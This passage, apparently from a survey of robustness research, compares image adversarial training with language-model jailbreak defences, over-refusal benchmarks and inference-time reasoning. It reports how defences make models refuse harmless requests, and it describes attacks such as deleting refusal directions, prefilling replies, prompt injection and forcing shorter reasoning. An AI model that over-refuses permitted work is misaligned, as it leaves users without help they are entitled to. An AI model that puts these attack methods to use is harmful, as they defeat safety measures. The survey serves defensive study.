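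Their best network has 73.7% robust accuracy and later served as the basis for MeanSparse's top CIFAR-10 entry. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will keep rising slowly with more computation and level off at about 90%. They conclude that going far beyond their record by scaling alone is impractical.

They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. People also got some of these wrong, and the researchers estimate that human accuracy under the same attack would be about 90% too. Some of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels. The study was small, so the match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck, but the result weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. Such a change can't turn one CIFAR-10 picture into another, but it can apparently make a small, blurry picture ambiguous. Pang and colleagues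 had this case in mind when they criticised the usual definition of robustness. The last ten points of missing robust accuracy may therefore come from a fault in the test, though the 16 points between the record and the ceiling would still reflect a weakness of the network.

ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10 of whether scale closes the gap. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* set a record on ImageNet in 2024 and introduced AdvXL, a training method designed to reduce the compute needed for large runs. Most of the training uses shrunken images and weak attacks, and a short final stage uses full-size images and stronger attacks. The largest network, which had about one billion weights and trained on five billion examples from the web, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

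This model beats the most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench by about five points in clean accuracy and nine in robust accuracy. It is also more accurate than many ordinary classifiers in use. But CoCa, the best ordinary network in VanillaBench, is 7.1 points ahead in clean accuracy. CoCa also had a huge amount of extra data, but it is about twice as large, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that on ImageNet an ordinary network makes better use of such resources, at least for clean accuracy, and that scale has narrowed the gap but not closed it.

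### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Developers who already own an accurate ordinary classifier can avoid retraining it. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined one with a robust classifier in *MixedNUTS*. Both networks give a probability for every class, and the system averages them:

$$p_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

Simply averaging the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one would work poorly, because an ordinary classifier under attack is often extremely confident in a wrong answer. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference in confidence, using a formula with only three adjustable numbers, and then averages the two classifiers' outputs.

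This example uses invented probabilities for a picture of a cat, with α = 0.6. Without an attack, the ordinary classifier gives "cat" 95%, while the robust one gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%. The mixture gives "cat" 62%, which corrects the robust classifier's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary classifier gives "dog" 99%, but the robust one gives "cat" 95%, so the mixture gives "cat" about 57% and is still right.

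On CIFAR-100, mixing two networks raised clean accuracy from 75.2% to 83.1% and lowered robust accuracy only from 42.7% to 41.8%, even against attacks designed for the mixture. Gaining about eight points of clean accuracy for one point of robust accuracy is a far better tradeoff than adjusting the robustness weight in TRADES usually gives. However, the system has to run both networks on every picture, so the developer or the user has to supply extra compute for each query. Its clean accuracy is also still 13 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model.

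### Gains on both measures in 2026

Some recent work tries to improve both clean accuracy and robustness without extra data. Wang, Ye and colleagues studied boundary samples, which are pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these pictures barely affected the network's final robustness and could improve clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other pictures seriously reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore appears to lose some clean accuracy by training on attacks that add little robustness.

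Their method uses a reduced attack on boundary samples. It also attacks two copies of each picture, cropped or otherwise modified in different ways, and blends the results. The network is trained so that its output on the blended picture matches the corresponding blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 47.9%. The larger WideResNet-28-10 gained 0.05 and 0.8 points, respectively.

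Both scores rose, so standard adversarial training does not achieve the best available trade-off. But the improvement is small compared with the gap of more than eleven points between the better ResNet-18 and the ordinary one that Hou and Liu trained. Wang, Ye and colleagues leave the method's computing demands to future work.

Hou and Liu's own method seems to come much closer to removing the gap. The network takes the expected attack size as an extra input, and small added layers use it to adjust the network's internal signals. These layers increase the number of weights by 4.6% and add almost no computation per picture. The ResNet-18 version has 93.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network, and 45.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

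Those two scores come from different settings of the extra input. The network scores 93.9% only when the operator sets that input to indicate no attack.

| Attack size the network expects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| 1/255 | 92.9% | 22.2% |
| 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

Attacks come without warning, so a cautious operator would have to use the last setting all the time, which puts clean accuracy 7.7 points below the ordinary network's. This setting still improves on standard adversarial training at 8/255, which gave 84.1% and 43.1% with the same architecture. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network has to be given the threat level and suggest that a detector might estimate it, though an attacker might fool the detector too.

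### Why claims of cheap robustness need checking

A defence that seems to make a network robust without reducing its accuracy may not work. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a defence published at a leading computer security conference. The classifier had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would be a small loss of accuracy for a robust network. When he ran the developers' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is meant to lower it.

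A working attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so the result was a sign that the test was faulty. After Carlini made a very small correction to the test, accuracy under attack fell to 5%. The defence had kept its clean accuracy high because it had gained almost no robustness.

Schwinn and colleagues write that later tests exposed flaws in most new defences that lacked mathematical guarantees, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. They recommend two simple checks: an attack with more computation should do at least as much damage as one with less, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since it could replace the entire picture. The network that resisted changes of 6/255 but failed at 2/255 shows why developers need to test several attack sizes, not only the one used in training.

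Some real gains also look smaller under stronger attacks. Wang, Ye and colleagues' ResNet-18 beat standard adversarial training by 2.7 points under a ten-step PGD attack but by 1.2 under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's runs, ELLE averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack. The figures in the tables above for the free method and for Hou and Liu's networks come from PGD, so they are probably somewhat too high.

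Carlini was also pessimistic about the defences that do work. He showed that early progress on AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 test suggested robust accuracy would reach 90% within a few years, but that progress then slowed to what he called a plateau, despite thousands of papers. He still regarded image classifiers as the easy case for evaluation. He said he could find out within two days whether a new image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

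## Training language models to resist jailbreaks: effects on helpfulness and ability

Circuit breakers are a 2024 defence that trains a language model to produce nonsense when it begins a harmful answer. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The defended model was much harder to jailbreak, and its average score on three general tests fell by less than a point. But the model refused 83.3% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, up from 1.7%. A developer who checked only attacks and general tests would have missed this rise in refusals.

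Refusing harmless requests is a different problem from losing accuracy on images, because a chatbot that refuses may still be able to answer. A chatbot's refusal boundary is the line between requests it answers and requests it declines. Training can move this boundary towards caution, so that the chatbot stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

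A robustness score for a language model means little without a score on harmless requests. Suppose training reduces the number of jailbreaks that succeed from 30 in 100 to 5 in 100. If the model's refusals of harmless requests rise from 5 in 100 to 40 in 100, it may only have become more cautious. If they stay at 5 in 100, it has learned to recognise disguised harm.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

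XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A typical prompt asks how to kill a computer process, which resembles a harmful request only because of the word "kill". An evaluator sends the prompts to a model and classifies each reply as a refusal or an answer.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) report the compliance rate, which is the share of XSTest prompts that a model answers. Their program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases. This takes little compute, but it can miss an evasive reply or count a useful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. They used only 50 XSTest prompts, so one reply changes the result by two percentage points. Chen and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge the replies to OR-Bench, and report the share of refusals.

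Both tests deliberately use borderline prompts, so they overstate how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. Coalson and Hong also sent their models 1,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection. One of the defences they tested reduced average compliance across five models from 92% to 61% on XSTest, but only from 98% to 94% on Alpaca. The drop on Alpaca is small, but it still means that about four more requests in every hundred go unanswered.

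### Training on known attacks

The closest equivalent of adversarial training on images works as follows.

1. Collect harmful requests, along with disguised versions that get past the model.
2. Pair each one with a refusal.
3. Add harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture, that is, continue its training on these examples.
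5. Attack the new model, add whatever succeeds to the collection, and repeat.

Step 5 takes a lot of computation because each new attack requires a search over wordings. The resulting protection can also be limited to the kinds of attack used in training. Chen and colleagues tested this with AlphaSteer, an earlier defence that adjusts a model's internal signals and learns from examples of known attacks. They scored the model's replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful help. After training on one kind of attack, the model averaged 8.8 against that kind and 32.3 against five others. Adding a second kind to the training examples cut the score for that kind from 35.8 to 1.9, but the model still scored 37.5 and 38.4 against the two strongest remaining kinds.

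Augmented refusal training is a variant that takes less compute. Its training examples contain the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to comply. In Coalson and Hong's tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama3-8B from 10.9% to 2.2%, but XSTest compliance fell from 98% to 26%. On Gemma2-9B, XSTest compliance stayed at 100%, but the jailbreak success rate fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

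### Perturbing internal activations

A developer can avoid the search over wordings by attacking the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Unlike words, activations can change by any small amount, so gradients show which changes do the most harm. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses this fact:

1. Run a harmful request through the model.
2. Search for a change to the activations, within a size limit, that makes a harmful answer likely.
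3. Keep that change in place and adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway.
4. Train on ordinary requests as well, to preserve normal answers.

LAT uses the same minimisation and maximisation that Mądry and colleagues used for images, but adds δ inside the network instead of to the input. A related method, CAT, adds δ to the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Coalson and Hong list eleven forward and eleven backward passes per weight update for both LAT and CAT, the same number as for ten-step PGD on images. The limit on the size of δ is harder to interpret than the 8/255 limit for images, because nobody knows which disguised prompts would produce activations within it.

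Circuit breakers need no search for a worst case:

1. Run text that contains harmful answers through the model and through a frozen copy of it.
2. Adjust the model's weights so that its activations on this text stop resembling the copy's.
3. On ordinary text, keep the activations close to the copy's.

If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the activations it needs to continue are no longer there.

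Chen and colleagues compared circuit breakers and LAT with their own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small added network shifts the activations towards refusal while the model answers. Training alternates between simulating jailbroken activations that this network fails to correct and updating the network to correct them. It also heavily penalizes shifts in the activations of harmless requests.

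| Model | Defence | Harm score under attack | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 14.9 | 7.4% | 63.9% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0% | 63.0% |
| | LAT | 5.1 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Adversarially trained steering | 4.0 | 16.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 59.7 | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3% | 57.3% |
| | LAT | 6.7 | 32.3% | 56.8% |
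| | Adversarially trained steering | 5.3 | 20.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 33.3 | 4.6% | 79.4% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.7 | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| | LAT | 5.8 | 28.3% | 75.1% |
| | Adversarially trained steering | 4.5 | 23.3% | 76.8% |

The general tests cover science questions, common misconceptions and school arithmetic. On two of the three models, scores on these tests fall by about two points or less, while over-refusal rises by 9 to 82 points.

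Over-refusal also varies far more than robustness does. Circuit breakers and steering leave Mistral-7B with almost the same harm score, but the model refuses four times as many harmless questions with circuit breakers as with steering. That level of robustness therefore doesn't require high over-refusal. Part of the difference may come from the training data, because the steering method was trained on 500 OR-Bench prompts, which are similar to the questions in the test.

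The steered Mistral-7B is also less robust against an attacker who targets it specifically. When Chen and colleagues optimised one type of attack against it, that attack's harm score rose from 7.1 to 15.5. The undefended model scored 63.3.

They combine the two sides by subtracting the over-refusal rate from the average score on the general tests. Mistral-7B with circuit breakers scores −26 on this measure. The formula gives one more refusal per hundred borderline questions the same weight as one more wrong answer per hundred test questions. A medical information service, whose users often ask borderline questions, would give over-refusal more weight than a company selling a coding assistant would.

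### Several independent routes to refusal

In February 2026, Coalson and Hong proposed an explanation for why trained refusals break so easily. They start from an earlier finding that a model's tendency to refuse lies largely along one direction in the space of its activations. A simple estimate of this direction is the difference between two averages:

$$r = \text{average activation on harmful prompts} - \text{average activation on harmless prompts}$$

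Removing it from an activation *h* leaves

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), then *h′* is (0, 4). Four ordinary models that refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests answered between 60% and 92% of them after this one deletion. The six kinds of jailbreak that Coalson and Hong tested also weakened the signal along this direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call such alignment "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power fails.

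Their method, fail-closed alignment, trains the model to refuse in several ways:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model refusing.
2. Add it to a list, and remove every direction on the list whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, so that it has to develop another route.
4. On harmless prompts, with nothing removed, keep its outputs close to those of the original model.
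5. Repeat, ten times in the main experiments.

Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama3-8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. When the researchers removed only the latest direction in each round of training, the model went back to using earlier ones, and removing all ten after training raised the share to 97%.

The next table shows Coalson and Hong's results, averaged over five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion weights. DeepRefusal is an earlier method that removes a single refusal direction at random places in the network during training. For the conversation score, another model rates replies from 0 to 10.

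| Defence | Jailbreak success | XSTest compliance | General tests | Conversation score | Forward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 | – |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 4.9 | 1 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 5.6 | 11 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 5.9 | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 5.8 | 1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 6.3 | 2 |

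Fail-closed alignment gives the best result in every column except computation, where it is close to the lowest. Its jailbreak success rate is only slightly lower than LAT's, and the difference could be due to chance, but its lead in helpfulness is large. The paper's headline compliance figure of 88.5% averages XSTest with the much easier Alpaca instructions. On XSTest alone, the trained models refuse one in five harmless prompts.

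The XSTest comparison is also biased towards the new method, because its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts with helpful answers. A later result suggests how much training on such prompts can help. On Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 IBM model, compliance rose from 94% before training to 100% afterwards, while jailbreak success fell from 46.0% to 1.9%. Developers can reasonably train on borderline harmless prompts, but they then need to test on a different collection to see whether the improvement extends beyond that style of question.

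In step 4, a weight λ sets how strongly training protects harmless answers. Coalson and Hong varied it on Gemma2-2B. With λ at 0, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time and the model answered 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ at 2, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time and the model answered 94.5%. The weight plays the same role as the one in TRADES, but the trade-off here is much more favourable. A developer who reported only the results with λ at 0 could claim almost perfect robustness, although the model would refuse most harmless prompts.

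Harder tests found weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. An attacker who could vary each request up to 7,200 times succeeded on 14% of requests to the trained Llama2-7B, compared with 98% for the original. An attacker who could write the opening words of the model's reply succeeded more than 80% of the time against the trained Llama3-8B, the model that was jailbroken least often in the main test. This attack is possible on many open models because the person running them controls all of the text.

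The project used about 5,200 hours of GPU time, roughly 80% of it to generate jailbreaks for testing and 6% to train models. A developer could therefore need far more computation to establish how well the defence works than to train a model with it.

### Consistency training

Models usually refuse a harmful request when someone states it plainly. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. In an earlier form of the method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model writes its reply to the plain request once, and developers fine-tune it to reproduce that text when it receives the disguised version. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained this way tends to memorise the wording of the examples. Their alternative,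 published in May 2026, trains the model on its own current replies:

1. Make two copies of the model: a student, whose weights will change, and a teacher, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Give the student a disguised harmful request and let it write a reply.
3. Give the teacher the plain request, and compute how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of the student's reply.
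4. Adjust the student so that it becomes less likely to write tokens the teacher would have avoided.
5. Repeat with new replies from the updated student.

The training signal for token *y<sub>t</sub>* is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{disguised request}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{plain request})$$

where π is the probability that each copy gives to the token, taking into account the reply so far. Suppose the student opens with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 80%, and the teacher gives that word 1%. The signal is then log 80, or about 4.4, and training pushes the student strongly away from the word. When the two probabilities match, the signal is zero.

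Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested the models on other requests. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks. For the other, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and allowed it up to 40 attempts per request. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a length limit.

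| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
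| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper's summary and main text give somewhat different figures for BCT. The figures used here come from its detailed tables, which also include the margins of error.

BCT scored perfectly against the fixed jailbreaks on Qwen3-4B, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on one request in six. This is the language-model version of a defence that resists only the attack used in training. The adaptive attacker almost never succeeded against on-policy training, but that doesn't establish that on-policy training is secure. The attacking model had only seven billion weights, and a person or a stronger model might find disguises that it missed.

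### The safety tax on reasoning

Researchers sometimes use the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability a model loses through safety training. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, lost a lot. On-policy training lowered its GPQA score by 19 points and its MATH-500 score by 22, both far outside the margins of error. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title is accurate only relative to BCT, and the two methods nearly tied on this model's mathematics. The other two models kept most of their ability in science and mathematics, but all three became worse at following instructions.

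Some of this loss may not be a loss of knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that had only lost knowledge could still score about 25% by guessing. After BCT, Qwen3-8B scored 16.7% and gpt-oss-20b 3.5%, so these models must often have failed to give a usable answer, either because they refused or because their replies broke down. Han and colleagues do report that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse far more harmless requests. A general test can therefore detect over-refusal when it is severe enough to affect ordinary questions, but not the milder kind that circuit breakers produced, which affects only borderline questions.

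The mix of training data probably affects how much ability a model loses. The jailbreak training used only harmful requests, repeated 12 to 18 times for the Qwen models, so it rarely rewarded a model for solving a problem. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues used the same method to stop models agreeing with users' mistakes. They trained on 14,222 pairs of prompts built from about 5,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, and gpt-oss-20b stayed within about seven points of its original scores. Coalson and Hong used almost as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, and their models lost only half a point on general tests. But those tests were easier, and none of the models was trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for reasoning models.

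Consistency training also assumes that the disguise adds nothing relevant. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim, and the trained model refuses, just as it would refuse a plain request for a phishing script. That is the intended result if the user wants a phishing script, but a screenwriter who sent the same prompt would also have been refused. The jailbreak results don't include scores on XSTest or OR-Bench, so they don't show how many legitimate requests of this kind the model refuses because of the training.

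### Model size, and the balance between attack and defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether these problems would go away in larger models. They turned open language models into classifiers that give one of two answers, such as whether or not an email is spam. Most of the work used the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 family, from half a billion to 14 billion. The attacks added text to an input without changing its correct label. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original input correctly, so that errors from lack of ability weren't mistaken for fragility.

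Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. In the film review task, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

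Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked 200 inputs, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from more than 90% to less than 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the larger models used more computation in total.

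Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or rose during this training, unlike in most of the image experiments. This may be because these attacks add irrelevant text and leave the original message intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore the addition without losing useful evidence. Pixel changes, however, affect the fragile features that help an image classifier identify the picture.

Both sides can spend more, so Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. The relationship is roughly

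$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}$$

with *s* below 1 at every model size. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. The exponent was worse still for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

However, larger models took more computation to attack at a given defence budget, and this advantage grew with size. If it kept growing, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation, and it also assumes that the defender has trained against roughly the right attack. Models trained against attack text at the end of an input gained some protection when the text appeared slightly earlier, and larger models gained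 more. No model of any size gained reliable protection when the text came at the beginning.

### From small open models to frontier systems

The jailbreak experiments used models with 2 to 20 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Fail-closed training reduced jailbreak success on one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, from 28.5% to 1.1%, while XSTest compliance rose from 94% to 96% and the score on general tests fell from 68.4% to 68.0%. Even a single result on a small model is enough to show that much greater resistance to a given set of attacks doesn't always make a model noticeably less helpful or able.

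The size of the drop in compliance is much harder to generalize to other models. The same training lowered XSTest compliance by 26 points on Llama2-7B, 10 on Gemma2-2B and 24 on the larger Gemma2-9B. When Coalson and Hong then retrained Gemma2-9B by adjusting only a small set of added weights, its average compliance on XSTest and Alpaca rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, with little change in robustness. If one technical choice matters that much, a figure from one small model is weak evidence of how much compliance a frontier developer's model would lose after months of tuning.

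The attackers differ as well. Someone who has a model's weights can compute gradients through it or delete its refusal directions, which a customer of a hosted chatbot cannot do. But frontier models attract skilled attackers who try for weeks, and the automated attacks in these experiments are a poor substitute for them. Commercial developers may also add separate screening models or let the model reason for longer before it answers, so its trained refusals don't have to stop every attack alone.

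Anyone can compare an open model before and after a defence is applied. For most commercial systems, only the developer has the version trained without the defence, so outsiders can measure how often the product refuses harmless requests but cannot tell how many of those refusals result from robustness training.

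## Inference-time compute as the price of robustness

Adversarial training changes a model's weights once, before release. A developer can also make a model harder to fool by letting it use more inference-time compute, the computation it does while answering. The extra computation is needed for every query, but it requires no retraining, and the developer can raise it for risky queries and lower it for the rest. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that longer reasoning made two of the company's language models more robust without lowering their ordinary performance. If this holds generally, developers can make models more robust without losing accuracy, though answers will be slower and more expensive to produce.

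### Noisy copies and cleaned pictures

Image researchers were already buying robustness this way. Randomized smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote comes with a guarantee. If a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change to the picture with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> size below

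$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The developer has to estimate *p* by running the classifier, so a stronger guarantee takes more calls. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, *p* is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, and *R* is 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, *p* is at least 99.993% and *R* is 3.8σ. Making *R* two and a half times as large therefore takes a thousand times as many calls. Adding more noise also increases *R*, but it hides detail, so the classifier makes more mistakes on unattacked pictures.

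Diffusion purification tries to clean a picture before classifying it. It adds noise to drown out the attacker's change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined this with smoothing in 2023 by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. With one cleaning pass per copy, 100 copies take 200 network runs. Some purifiers remove the noise gradually, and cleaning one picture in 100 steps before classifying it takes 101 runs.

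Zaremba and colleagues point out that the developer still has to choose the noise with a particular kind of attack in mind. Noise that hides small pixel changes gives no guarantee against a rotated picture. The nearest equivalent for text is to reword a prompt before the model reads it. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work which found that rewording can lower performance, and that an attacker may find a prompt that becomes the attack once the system rewords it.

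### Longer reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often attacks succeeded. They gave the models no special defensive instructions except in the image experiments. They also varied the attacker's effort to see which side gained when both used more compute.

Many of the tests used arithmetic or competition mathematics. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker controlled the text between them. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers tried three main attacks:

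- The attacker filled the space with examples that gave the kind of wrong answer it wanted. Its effort was the length of this text.
- A second language model wrote an attack, learned how the target had responded and tried again, up to 25 times.
- An attacker with access to the model's weights inserted vectors in place of words and optimised them by gradient descent.

Longer lists of examples succeeded more often, but for a list of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. At the lowest reasoning settings, the model sometimes resisted the "seven times" attack only because it had not reasoned enough to follow the attacker's pattern, so that attack's success rate rose before it fell. Longer reasoning also helped on nearly every task against attackers who inserted optimised vectors, which customers of a hosted model cannot do. However, attackers who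 could insert enough unrestricted vectors succeeded almost every time.

In the web-page test, where hidden instructions told the model to output "COMPROMISED", longer reasoning cut the success rate to zero in most settings.

Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

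| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of inference-time compute roughly doubled the work of finding a successful prompt. That would deter a casual user more than a patient one. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time at the lowest level and about 90% of the time at the highest.

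### Having a clear rule and applying it

Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference between these results by comparing a safety policy to a law and the model to the judge who applies it. For a model to behave safely under attack, the policy must exist, and the model must know it, tell instructions apart from data, and apply the policy correctly to unfamiliar cases. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with the last of these requirements.

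The mathematics tests have a clear rule for correct behaviour, since the prompt specifies which text to ignore and each problem has one right answer. Requests for harmful help often have no such rule. In one example, the original request asked how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, and the attacker's version asked how people had done so in the past. The model described some common forms of plagiarism, and the automated grader counted this as a violation, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in the answer.

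A language model that was allowed to reword harmful requests freely soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's learned policy rather than a failure of robustness. Their explanation fits the plagiarism case, but the danger remains. An attacker who gets useful information by asking an innocent-looking question has succeeded, even if the model followed its policy perfectly. To prevent this, the developer would need a better policy or some way to judge a user's purpose, and extra reasoning provides neither.

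Longer reasoning did help against a fixed collection of jailbreaks. The researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 forbidden requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies. Scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. The contrast with the rewording attack suggests that reasoning helps a model recognize a disguised request when the underlying request clearly breaks a rule, but not when the attacker can change the request so that it is unclear whether it breaks one.

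### Ordinary performance

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Hou and Liu's small CIFAR-10 network by 11 points. Zaremba and colleagues stress that longer reasoning instead improves performance on clean inputs, because OpenAI uses the same change to make its o1 models better at ordinary tasks. Most of the support for this comes from OpenAI's earlier work, but Zaremba and colleagues also test it directly with images. A version of o1 that accepts images became more accurate on both attacked images and the unaltered originals as it reasoned for longer.

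This is good evidence that the method does not reduce ability, but weaker evidence about helpfulness, because none of the tasks in the summary measures over-refusal.

More reasoning does not help on every query. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. The model had apparently got stuck in unproductive loops, which Zaremba and colleagues call "nerd sniping", and an attacker might cause such loops on purpose. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One prompt that did this greatly increased the success of attacks on o1-mini but was less effective on o1-preview. A developer can detect this kind of attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

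### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides o1's intermediate reasoning from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, whose operators can read every step. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly. When a model reached a set limit of between 100 and 16,000 tokens, they told it to give a final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

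The gain was similar to OpenAI's when judged by final answers alone. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. The rate at which it protected a secret contained in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. The prompts told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, so the rule was again clear. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

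The results reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for malicious content. By this measure, one 14-billion-weight model's robustness to injections fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They explain the fall with a simple model. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, then over *L* tokens

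$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful token})\;\ge\;1-(1-p)^L$$

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

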